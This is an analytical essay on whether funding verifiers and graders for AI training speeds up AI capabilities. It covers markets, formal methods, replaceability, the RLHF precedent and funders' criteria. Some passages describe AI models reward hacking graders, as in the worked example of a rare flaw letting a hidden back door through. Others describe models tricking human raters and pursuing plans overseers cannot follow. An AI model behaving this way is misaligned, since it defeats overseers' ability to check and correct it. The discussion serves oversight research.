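A bad grader can waste more money on computing than the task cost to buy. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost of a single task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each, at $15 per million tokens, the task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has a reason to argue against cheap ones. The estimate also assumes longer attempts than were typical when Mechanize made it, and it would be proportionally lower for a laboratory that pays less than $15 per million tokens. Even at half the estimate, a $200 task with a broken grader would waste $1,200 of computing, six times its price.

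Investors have put $86 million into three companies in this market. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's backers include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among the investors in a company that simulates workplaces. Halluminate, which sells environments for finance, has nine employees, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). It claims to have four top US laboratories as customers and annualized revenue in the middle of the eight-figure range, or very roughly $50 million. Annualized revenue assumes that recent sales will continue for a year. The investors are betting on future demand, so adding their $86 million to the laboratories' spending would count some of the same activity twice.

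Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing also sell environments. Their main advantage is finding many people to write tasks quickly. Mercor's growth depends on the biggest AI companies, according to documents seen by The Information. The laboratories are doing more of the work themselves, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret.

Expert-written rubrics belong to the same market, but less is publicly known about them. In an interview with Interconnects, the researcher Ross Taylor called rubrics a driving force behind projects such as DeepResearch and said they got too little attention on social media. Barber and Denain's price for a task includes its grader, so it doesn't show what a rubric costs by itself. The experts' work is also getting harder. One expert who helped train OpenAI's models told The Information that he could invent three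 or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that GPT-5 couldn't.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hard part was keeping quality high while making more tasks. Finding experts is fairly easy, but somebody has to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't just using a language model. One founder said this was what limited the company's revenue.

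Laboratories can buy thousands of tasks, but they may still lack a reliable way to tell good graders from bad ones, so their money may not soon get them every verifier they want. A grant that produced such a method would help overseers, but it would also remove a bottleneck that more spending in the market has not removed.

### Formal mathematics

Most of the money in formal mathematics pays for provers, which are systems that find proofs. The verifier is often Lean, which anyone can use for free. Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, raised $120 million in one funding round in late 2025, according to Quinn Dougherty's newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*

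AI laboratories build provers as well. According to Dougherty's newsletter, DeepSeek's Prover-V2 solved 57.5% of one set of theoretical computer science problems and 12% of another. OpenAI's olympiad team chose ordinary language over Lean because, according to Alex Wei, Lean is narrower and much more of the world can be reasoned about informally than formally. Brown still thought that a general model with a formal tool could be better than either alone.

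OpenAI has since invested in Lean proofs on a large scale, without a philanthropist having to persuade it. In October 2026 it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Outsiders can check the Lean proofs without access to the model, once they have confirmed that the formal statements are the intended ones.

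Companies are also moving from theorems to software. Dougherty's newsletter reports on a test with 12,504 formal specifications, in which language models had to write a program for each and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate for proving existing Dafny programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are from 2025, so current models probably do better. A grant to make models somewhat better at proving programs correct would compete with the AI laboratories and the mathematics companies.

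### How grants compare in size

Nobody can give a sensible ratio of commercial to charitable spending on verifiers, because the Anthropic figure includes a lot besides verifiers, and a grant for "AI safety" or "formal methods" may pay for one without listing it separately. The amounts that Dougherty mentions give some idea of scale. ARIA, a British public research funder, planned an eight-figure award for a team that would specialize in formal specifications and proofs, but cancelled it. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed is very roughly 10 to 100 times as much, though it was a proposed year of spending on every kind of environment, while the ARIA award was for one team.

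In 2025, Dougherty pointed readers to a smaller fund of up to $100,000 from the SL5 Taskforce, a security group, for work that included some uses of formal methods. The full amount would cover about a third of the price of one high-quality copy of Slack.

A grant of $1 million could buy between 500 and 5,000 ordinary tasks with graders, or about 50 simple website copies. A large laboratory could spend that much on one supplier in a quarter. Funding more of the kinds of graders that laboratories already buy in bulk would therefore probably add little capability, but also little safety, unless it gave overseers access they would not otherwise have. A new method could have a larger effect, even if the original grant was small, because a company could apply it to everything it buys.

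### What commercial incentives leave out

AI companies pay for some oversight work themselves. OpenAI built CriticGPT, Google DeepMind tested how people should work with its fact-checker, and Anthropic ran automated researchers on alignment failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* describes an OpenAI project in which a strong model learned to write solutions that a much weaker one could check. OpenAI said this also made the solutions easier for people to verify. So a funder can't assume that a verifier is neglected just because it is useful for safety. Better candidates for outside funding are verifiers whose benefits a company can't easily sell or use in training.

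#### Work with few customers

One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories care most about what is "valuable" and "quantifiable", and expected the fastest growth in office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records. Coding remained a large source of demand, but interest in mathematics might be shrinking because mathematics carries over less well to other skills. A verifier for arguments about whether an AI system is safe has no comparable market.

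The strongest evidence against this gap is that laboratories are customers too. They build environments themselves partly because they have expertise in AI research, and a company that wants AI to do its research will want to grade that research. This may cover alignment as well as capability, but most of the easy tasks are capability tasks. For example, Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public collection of environments, has offered to pay for one based on training a small language model as fast as possible, which can be graded with a clock. If OpenAI's general grader works as well as the press suggested, it could also cover small domains at little extra cost, and this gap would shrink considerably.

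Demand is also greater for training than for measurement. An employee of one supplier guessed that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to 1. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, a laboratory may drop the task for harder ones. An overseer might need the verifier most at that point, when people start to rely on the model but it still fails about 30% of the time.

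#### Specifications of safety properties

Dougherty argues that venture money for formal methods, especially Lean, does not improve AI security by default. Someone has to apply the tools to the right problems, such as the software that keeps an AI system from reaching parts of a computer it shouldn't. Dougherty expected most of the mathematics companies to move into software quality, which has more customers. At least one company insisted that it only wanted to solve mathematics problems.

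The missing part is often the specification. Even with better provers, people have to work out what a system must never do, write it down formally, and check that the formal version captures what they meant. In the large test of 12,504 tasks, people had already done this work before the models started. In a different test, models had to extract the specification from an ordinary description, then write the program and prove it correct. Even o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, passed less than 4% of the time. The two tests used different problems and o3-mini is now old, so the difference in results doesn't measure how hard specifications are.

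Dougherty wrote that someone "should absolutely be funding an org" for this work and asked whether anyone was doing it. Dougherty is well informed, but was asking a question rather than reporting a survey of the field. Dougherty also had a grant to promote formal methods for AI security, and so had a stake in the answer.

Commercial work can produce useful pieces, even though nobody is paying for a complete specification of what a safe AI system must do. The company BlueRock specified NOVA, a hypervisor, and proved it correct. A hypervisor is software that keeps several virtual computers separate on one machine, which is close to what containing an AI system would require. BlueRock later released the specifications and proofs under an open license. Another company, Logical Intelligence, makes a tool that searches code for security holes. Its customers seem to be mostly in cryptocurrency finance,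 but Dougherty thinks this kind of tool could help AI security by showing which parts of a system most need a proof.

#### Rare but severe false accepts

The people whom Barber and Denain interviewed ranked resistance to reward hacking above every other quality. One said that high reward "must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". This gives funders reason to doubt any claim that laboratories ignore false accepts. Laboratories lose money when a model learns to cheat, and suppliers may revise a grader many times to prevent it. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the problem remains.

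The case for a gap is narrower and rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a grader once in 100,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per task and five training runs, 1,000 tasks produce 320,000 attempts, so the model finds the flaw about three times and the average score hardly changes. Training might still reinforce the cheating, because a rare success gets a large reward relative to the other attempts in its group. The cheating would then become common, and the company would have a good chance of noticing. If it stays rare, the company has little reason to look for it. If the model later does ten million jobs under the same grader, the flaw would let through about 100 bad results. That may be acceptable for most office work, but not if one of the 100 is a hidden back door in important software.

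#### Tools that outsiders can inspect

Laboratories have good commercial reasons to keep their verifiers private. They pay several times more for exclusive environments and build others themselves, partly to hide what they are training for. Suppliers often don't know how a laboratory uses what it buys, and an outside auditor would know even less. One supplier's founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers used environments for reinforcement learning or to collect good examples for a model to imitate.

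Public alternatives exist. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Prime Intellect's Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann describe an environment as a package that includes the task, the software through which a model interacts with it, and the grading rubric. Anyone who can download such a package can inspect how it awards points. But Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in helping more companies train models. Publishing a grader so that auditors can find its flaws also makes it available to every developer, which is a problem for a funder who wants public inspection without adding to capability.

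## Whether the work would have happened anyway

AI laboratories already build and buy many verifiers, so a grant may pay for something that would soon have existed without it. Replaceability is the claim that someone else would soon have done the same work. *Replaceability* (jefftk, 2012) gives the example of a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week and so saves about 4,000 people over a 45-year career. If she retires at 47, the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people she would otherwise have saved.

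If a laboratory would have built a verifier three months after a grant recipient did, the grant brings the capability gain forward by three months. That does much less harm than causing a gain that would never otherwise have happened. But if overseers could have used the laboratory's version, the grant also does much less good.

For example, suppose each year of having the verifier early adds 10 units of safety and causes 4 units of harm. The grant has a net benefit of 6 units if the laboratory would otherwise have taken a year to build the verifier, and 1.5 units if it would have taken three months. If the harm were 10 and the safety gain 4, the grant would instead do a net harm of 6 or 1.5 units. For a single grant, replaceability changes the size of the net effect but not its sign. A funder can't use it to dismiss the capability gain and still count the whole safety gain.

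*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* makes a similar complaint about people who discount some kinds of work because AI systems will soon do it. It argues that the same discount should apply to alignment research, since alignment researchers also plan to hand much of their work to AI. The post also describes a view that seems common among these researchers, that laboratories will align models on tasks people can evaluate even without outside help, because otherwise the models won't do useful work. If that is right, a grant for a verifier on such tasks does little good, however safe the grant is.

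### What a grant can still change

The discount is the same for safety and capability only if the laboratory's verifier would have had the same quality, owner and use as the funded one. The two rarely match exactly, and the differences can make the grant better or worse.

Who owns the verifier may matter most. A laboratory that builds one for its own training usually keeps it private, so an outside auditor might never get to use it. A grant for a public version could give the auditor a tool years earlier while speeding up that laboratory's training by only three months. But the public version also helps smaller developers train their models, and they wouldn't have had the private one either. So a funder has to ask who would have had the verifier without the grant, as well as whether anyone would have built it.

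A grant-funded verifier can differ in quality from a laboratory's own because false alarms matter much less to a laboratory training a model than to a reviewer. If no laboratory would have reduced them, the grant deserves full credit for that improvement, even if a laboratory had already built everything else.

A laboratory and a grant recipient might use the same software differently. The laboratory might train on a good checker until its verdicts are no longer independent evidence, whereas the grant recipient could keep the checker out of training. In that case, the grant would provide independent evidence that would otherwise be missing, even if the laboratory would have built the same checker anyway.

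### Whether laboratories would adopt it

Funders who hope laboratories will use the oversight methods they pay for may change little, whether or not the methods improve capability. One commenter raised this problem in a discussion of research directions published by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The commenter worried that laboratories would find and use ordinary oversight methods anyway if the methods improved capability, and would otherwise ignore them because the evidence that they reduce risk was too weak to justify the cost.

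The commenter was discussing two methods, debate and MONA. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the flaws in their arguments. MONA is a training method that rewards a model for steps an overseer approves of, rather than for their eventual results. This gives the model less reason to pursue a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

The commenter did see some exceptions. A method might be easy to use but too hard to develop for laboratories to do it themselves. Researchers could show that leaving out a precaution leads to very bad results, which would give laboratories a reason to take it despite the burden. Or they could improve AI systems' skills that are especially important for safety, such as conceptual work on alignment, faster than ordinary training would.

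A researcher who had worked on MONA replied that laboratories might not notice the problem it solves. Suppose a coding model learns to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. When the program later fails, the developers blame bad luck and fix only that failure. They would discover the cause only if they tried MONA and saw that code from the MONA-trained model was involved in fewer later bugs. But their first attempt would probably perform badly, because they wouldn't know how to give useful approval at each step. Earlier research could lead a laboratory to adopt the method instead of just trying it once.

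The same researcher expected debate to involve many small design decisions and expensive rounds of experiments. A laboratory could therefore know about the idea for years without having a working version. The first commenter found at least the MONA scenario plausible and added a note to the original comment to admit having been somewhat wrong.

I would be harder on the dilemma than that exchange was, a funder might say, because it assumes that laboratories are the only customers.

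An outside auditor can use a verifier that no laboratory wants, and a regulator can require one. The dilemma is most serious for a verifier that helps only if a developer trains with it.

### How often someone else has the same idea

The idea that someone else would have done the work sounds plausible partly because of famous coincidences, such as Newton and Leibniz both inventing calculus. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for evidence on more ordinary ideas. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A later study of protein structures found that more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of them.

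Clancy uses these rates to estimate what happens when a researcher drops an idea. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% to 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

So most ordinary ideas may not be replaceable within two decades. The calculation assumes a constant yearly chance of finding an idea, which may be wrong, since an idea can become easier to find as the knowledge around it grows.

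Patents show even less duplication. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, which analyzes more than 11 million US patents, reports a 98% fall in the rate of patent interferences, where separate inventors claim the same invention. Patent law also affects how many interferences occur, but the text of the patents has also grown less similar.

Important ideas are more likely to be discovered anyway if people can see in advance that they matter. In one dataset, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years is 12%. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterward.

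This suggests that someone else would very likely build a general grader without the funder's help, because every laboratory can see its value, but might not build a checker for an obscure safety property. However, these rates come from academic science and patents, and AI laboratories have far more money and a much stronger reason to hurry than most of the people in those studies.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, shows how hard it is to judge a particular case. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, says that a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. The post argues that this delay drastically slowed progress. One reply countered that the technique caught on when models became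 good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect. Only the post's account implies that publishing the technique earlier would have done much harm.

### The precedent of human feedback

The closest precedent for a verifier grant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to train CriticGPT. In RLHF, the verifier is a model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and companies then used it to make commercial products.

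Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in 2023. He thought researchers had to get a simple method of human supervision working before they could study its failures or build anything better. More ambitious methods such as debate also need a way to learn from expensive judgments. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered this impractical, so he wanted to show it could work.

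Christiano also thought the capability side effect was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have turned to RLHF once it became commercially important. In what he called wild guesses, he said his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

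A critic replied that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic thought this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable because giving every comparable event that much credit would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment. He later noticed a flaw in this objection: for independent events, the squares of the effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred such events could each have moved it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

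The gap narrowed further when the critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large technology companies' internal spending. An increase of $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that total, which Christiano was probably willing to accept. Another commenter thought the total was much too high, because spending $50 billion in a year would mean hiring about 55,000 people at each of several companies. If the total was smaller, $10 billion would be a larger percentage increase.

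They still disagreed about what the money did. Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% rise in investment would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly toward general AI. That multiplier alone would raise one to two weeks to three to ten. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race, and their final estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

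Neither estimate isolates the effect of the early RLHF research. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so RLHF's share of the 8 to 16 weeks would be at least 4 to 8. If another team would have had the method ready somewhat later, the early research accounts for only part of that share. Nobody observed how long that delay would have been, so the effect could be several weeks or a few days.

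Later testimony supports parts of both views. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that a team could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. The team would have needed several rounds of people editing the model's answers and the model learning from the edits, which Schulman said would have been "non-trivial". So imitation was a real alternative, as Christiano had argued, but it was harder than just collecting good dialogues.

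Schulman also said that Google had been working on chatbots and that GPT-4, a much stronger model, had finished training in August 2022. This fits Christiano's view that the public would soon have discovered how good language models had become even without ChatGPT. But in an interview with Manke of UC Berkeley, Schulman said that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT before its release. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested it liked it but didn't rave about it, and its popularity surprised him. ChatGPT's importance was, in Clancy's terms, clearer afterward, and if its own developers didn't foresee the demand, other companies might not have hurried to build the same thing.

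The critic also offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a natural experiment. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Someone pointed out in reply that some earlier models without RLHF had avoided Bing's faults, so Microsoft may have trained it poorly. The claim about its training was also a guess, so the episode is weak evidence.

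Since then, reinforcement learning has become a central way to improve language models, including at DeepSeek, which had no part in OpenAI's early work. This makes it very likely that someone would eventually have used human feedback too. But it doesn't show when they would have done so, because everyone who came later could read the published research. Clancy notes the same difficulty in science, where people rarely rediscover an idea after they have heard of it.

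The safety gain also depended on timing. Christiano conceded that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with models like GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become useful with models roughly a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could have worked on something else until better models arrived. Similarly, a verifier that arrives two years early gives a developer two years of better training, but it may give overseers much less if they can't use it yet.

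### Whether early gains compound

Conjecture argues in a post that even a small acceleration can do a lot of harm because AI progress builds on itself. Moving an exponential curve up slightly at the start produces a large difference later, so on this view "someone would have done it soon" is a poor excuse. The argument is worth checking mathematically because, if it holds, almost any lead time would be dangerous.

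Let C be capability and k a constant. Under exponential growth:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ

If capability doubles every four months, k is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 per month. A sudden 1% boost multiplies C by 1.01 at that moment and at every later time. Without the boost, capability would have grown by 1% in a time Δt given by:

Δt = ln(1.01) / k = 4 × ln(1.01) / ln 2 ≈ 0.057 months ≈ 1.75 days

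The field therefore reaches every later threshold about 1.75 days sooner. The time saved doesn't depend on C₀ or the date of the boost. The absolute gap in capability grows, but progress also speeds up, so the field still crosses the gap in about 1.75 days.

Conjecture gives an example in which $2 billion of extra investment compounds at 20% a year, reaching about $12.4 billion after ten years. If the field started with $200 billion and grew at the same rate, it would have about $1,240 billion by then. The extra money would still be 1% of the total, or about 20 days of growth.

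Replies to the post made the same point about its graph. The boost drawn as "small" equaled all the progress the field would make in a third to a half of the remaining time. If such a boost brings dangerous AI in 10 years instead of 15, it must have equaled five years of progress.

One commenter suggested that the claim might hold under hyperbolic growth, where progress speeds up more than exponentially:

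dC/dt = kC²

Dividing by C² and integrating gives:

1/C(t) = 1/C₀ − kt

Capability becomes infinite when the right side reaches zero, so the time left is T = 1 / (kC₀). A 1% boost replaces C₀ with 1.01C₀ and reduces the time left to T / 1.01. With 60 months left, it saves:

60 − 60 / 1.01 ≈ 0.594 months ≈ 18 days

This is about ten times the exponential result, and here a 1% boost saves more time if it comes earlier, as Conjecture claimed. With 12 months left, the same boost would save only 3.6 days.

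However, most of the difference between 1.75 and 18 days comes from how fast the field is growing when the boost arrives. A hyperbolic curve with 60 months left takes 30 months to double, not four, so the field would have needed 18 days to make that 1% of progress itself. A hyperbolic curve that takes four months to double has only eight months left, and a 1% boost then saves about 2.4 days. In both models, a boost saves the time the field would have needed to make the same progress, and the time saved stays the same as growth compounds.

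A lasting change in the rate of growth is more serious. If a project makes AI progress 1% faster for the next 60 months, AI will reach the same level about 18 days sooner, even under exponential growth. This is why the dispute about ChatGPT was largely about investment and new competitors. A verifier could do much more harm by persuading companies to spend more on training for years than through its direct effect on one model.

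The lead could also shrink. Christiano argued that when AI looks less impressive than it could, people underestimate it and invest less, then catch up quickly once they notice. In a reply to Conjecture, one commenter guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring later dangers forward by only half a year, because hardware, investment and training people all take time. On that guess, safety work loses a year now and regains half a year later. If time close to the danger is worth twice as much for safety as time now, the loss and the gain cancel out. The commenter still thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance, but less harmful than it would seem without this effect.

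Someone at AI Impacts, a research group, shared preliminary data in which large advances in AI and other technologies did not seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterward. That counts against both the idea that the field slows down after a jump and the idea that it speeds up. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group had not done a rigorous statistical analysis.

Conjecture's post also warns that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher dismisses their own. This is right, and it applies to funders too. Twenty grants that each bring dangerous AI forward by 1.5 days would together bring it forward by a month. The safety gains add up as well, so funders should check that each grant's safety gain justifies the acceleration, even when the acceleration sounds small.

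### Estimating the speed-up from a grant

A commenter replying to Conjecture multiplied three numbers to estimate how much harm safety research as a whole does by speeding up capabilities. There are perhaps 1% to 10% as many safety researchers as AI researchers in general. Each might accelerate capabilities 10% as much as someone working on them directly. A month of faster capability progress might do ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. Multiplied together, these put the harm at 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work, and the commenter thought further corrections would bring it closer to 1%.

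The commenter considered the middle number the main source of disagreement. If it is 100% instead of 10%, the harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the benefit. Developers can use a verifier directly in a training loop, so 10% may be too low for many verifier grants even if it is reasonable for safety research on average.

A funder can make a similar estimate for a single grant:

speed-up = lead time × share of capability growth affected × chance of uptake

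Lead time is how much earlier developers have the verifier because of the grant. The share of growth affected is how much the verifier adds to the field's progress during that time, and the chance of uptake is the chance that developers train with it. If growth is 2% faster for three months, the field ends up 2% of three months ahead, or about two days, and the compounding result implies that it keeps that lead.

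The grants below are invented and all the inputs are illustrative:

| Grant | Lead time | Share of growth affected | Chance of uptake | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric grader | 3 months | 2% | 0.8 | About 1.5 days |
| Specification checker for critical software | 12 months | 0.2% | 0.3 | About 0.2 days |
| Held-out auditor of alignment research | 24 months | 0.1% | 0.2 | About 0.15 days |
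| General rubric grader, pessimistic inputs | 12 months | 10% | 1 | About 1.2 months |

Funding brings the general grader forward only a little, because laboratories already want one, but it speeds up AI progress the most because the grader affects so much more of that progress. Funding brings the auditor forward by two years but speeds up progress the least, since few developers would train on it and it would help them little if they did.

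With pessimistic inputs, the general grader's speed-up is 25 times as large. The longer lead time accounts for a factor of 4, the larger share of growth for a factor of 5, and treating uptake as certain for a factor of 1.25. Better evidence about uptake would therefore hardly change the estimate for this grant. A funder would learn more by finding out how close laboratories are to building the same grader and how much a model improves when trained with it.

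Whether the grant is worth making can depend on whether the loss is 1.5 days or 1.2 months. If 1,000 people work on AI safety, as in the earlier rough calculation, losing 1.5 days means losing about four person-years of preparation, and losing 1.2 months means losing about 100. A grant that pays for 20 person-years of useful work is a net gain in the first case and a large net loss in the second.

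If the pessimistic case has a 10% chance of being right and the central estimate has a 90% chance, the expected speed-up is about five days. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the pessimistic case, so a funder who uses only the most likely inputs will underestimate the expected speed-up.

The auditor's low figure depends on the auditor being narrow and not being used in training. If judging alignment research required general skill at judging arguments, the share of growth affected might be 2% instead of 0.1%. The speed-up would then be about 2.9 days, twice that of the general grader. If developers also obtained the auditor and the chance of uptake rose to 0.8, the speed-up would be nearly 12 days. A long lead time is good for safety when only overseers use the verifier, but it increases the harm if developers start training on the verifier.

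## Criteria that funders and researchers use

Calls for proposals that could fund a verifier mostly list relevance, feasibility and the team's ability to do the work as criteria. Few include a criterion for what the work might add to AI capability. Researchers have proposed more direct tests for their own projects, but these tests give different results about which verifiers should be funded.

### What the calls ask

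The US National Science Foundation opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023 with about $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy. The program funded ways to show with high confidence that systems built on machine learning are safe, which can include verifiers. Its rules excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy. For example, a team could not propose a more accurate image classifier and count its fewer mistakes as a safety improvement.

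This rule would let through proposals with the opposite problem, which is the one verifiers usually cause. The project improves oversight directly, and capability rises later, when a developer trains on the result.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had two relevant funding calls that closed in April 2025. Through the larger one, its *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical AI safety, it expected to spend about $40 million over five months in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Several of the call's 21 research areas involve verifiers. Open Philanthropy invited studies of when AI systems trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores, and it was especially interested in stress tests of oversight methods such as debate.

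The funder does not ask applicants about capability gains in the main text of that call. It says only that it may ask them to connect their proposal to the risks that motivated the call. A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes each research area in detail.

The choice of research areas probably serves partly as a rule. In many of them, funded researchers attack a safety method to find out where it fails, which gives a developer less to train on than a better grader would. But this kind of filter has a drawback. In the discussion *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, one commenter regretted that so little of the call was about building AI systems that do what their developers intend.

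The other call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, shows how easily a good test becomes a good training environment. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks for dangerous skills, such as automated AI research and cyberattacks, with tasks that take top experts days. High scores had to correspond to real ability. Ideally, grading would be continuous instead of pass or fail, and critics or automatic graders would give the AI agent feedback during the task.

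Evaluators have good reason to want these features, since a pass-or-fail score may stay at zero until a model is already dangerous. But the features also meet two of Wei's conditions for a task that is easy to train on, which are that the score tracks real quality and can rank solutions. A laboratory that obtained such a benchmark for AI research could use it to train a model that is better at AI research.

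Open Philanthropy's funding call asked for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into "optimization targets", and it required benchmark builders to keep a representative test set private. The private set keeps the measurement valid if a model has been trained on the public questions, but it doesn't stop anyone from training on those questions with the published grader.

According to *Coefficient Giving*, a page by the research training program MATS, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team writes assessments of importance, neglectedness and tractability for projects it seeks out itself. Neglectedness is partly about counterfactual impact. None of the three criteria is about harm, so an assessor using them has to remember to subtract the capability gain when judging importance.

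The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. Grants typically ran from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage: relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. None of these criteria mentions capability gains, and neither do any of the 74 questions in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), which cover matters such as payment dates and whether doctoral students can apply.

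The criterion on practical use covers how a team will share its findings and how the work meets the needs of industry. This makes sense for most alignment research, but it favors verifiers that laboratories will want to adopt. The coalition includes Anthropic, and AISI allows each member to score full applications by its own criteria, so a company that trains frontier models may have some say in which verifiers get money. Some members may have rules about capability that applicants can't see in the guidance.

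AISI's research agenda comes closer to a rule. Its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for a benchmark of how well reward models judge research advice, and asks the benchmark's developers to show that scores are uncorrelated with general progress from RLVR and more computing power. It also asks for realistic alignment problems on which larger models do no better, or even worse. Both requests direct funding toward problems that scaling alone won't solve, much as Ren and colleagues recommended. But neither limits the capability gain if an AI developer trains a model on the resulting benchmark or problems.

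The listing site OpenGrants reports in *The Alignment Project* that the program's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. AISI says in its own *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, but that it expects to make other academic grants.

Some funders aim for capability gains. Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 with $9.2 million to speed up mathematics with AI, including through tools for formal proof. If these tools lead to a better prover, the fund has succeeded. The fund never set out to avoid capability gains, so it shouldn't be faulted for them, but a safety funder that shares the cost of such a tool should count that improvement as a possible side effect.

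A funder that offers a prize can test finished work before paying, while a grant-maker has to predict the results from a proposal. For example, SafeBench, a competition that the Center for AI Safety opened in 2024, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. Judges can run a finished benchmark on many models to see what it measures, and they could in principle also train a small model on it.

### ARIA's cancelled award

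The best-documented decision is from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British public funder whose award for formal methods never went ahead. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program sought mathematical guarantees that an AI system was safe in a particular use, such as running part of an electricity grid. The plan set aside £18 million for a single organization to do the machine-learning research.

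ARIA's *TA2*, an early request for expressions of interest, sets four objectives. The first three are for AI systems to help write formal models of the world, reason correctly from those models, and verify whether a plan meets a safety specification. The fourth is for researchers to use these capabilities to train agents whose behavior stays within guaranteed limits for a set period. The award would therefore have paid for both a verifier and a way to train agents with it.

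ARIA wanted to keep the results from spreading. The organization would have worked in a secure environment, with serious measures to prevent leaks of model weights and even of most concrete algorithmic ideas. ARIA expected it to protect most inventions as trade secrets and to keep much of its research private by default. It could still share information with partners abroad, particularly where this made their systems safer together.

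ARIA issued its formal call, *Safeguarded AI*, in June 2025. ARIA barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. Either could instead set up an affiliated British non-profit with a separate board and the sole mission of ensuring that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources. The call asked them to propose their own terms for intellectual property.

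ARIA justified the strict governance by the global significance of the capabilities and the "potential externalities in case of insufficient risk management or security". This is the closest the call comes to a rule about capability side effects. ARIA treated the danger as something that good management and security can contain. It did not ask applicants how much the research might speed up AI even if the organization did everything right, for instance by showing other developers that the approach worked.

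To show their counterfactual impact, applicants had to propose measures of progress for each objective and test existing tools on them to establish a baseline. They then had to predict how much their own work would change the scores over two years, accounting for general improvements in AI. Such a forecast is useful because it lets a funder compare the promised result with what commercial models would probably achieve by the same date.

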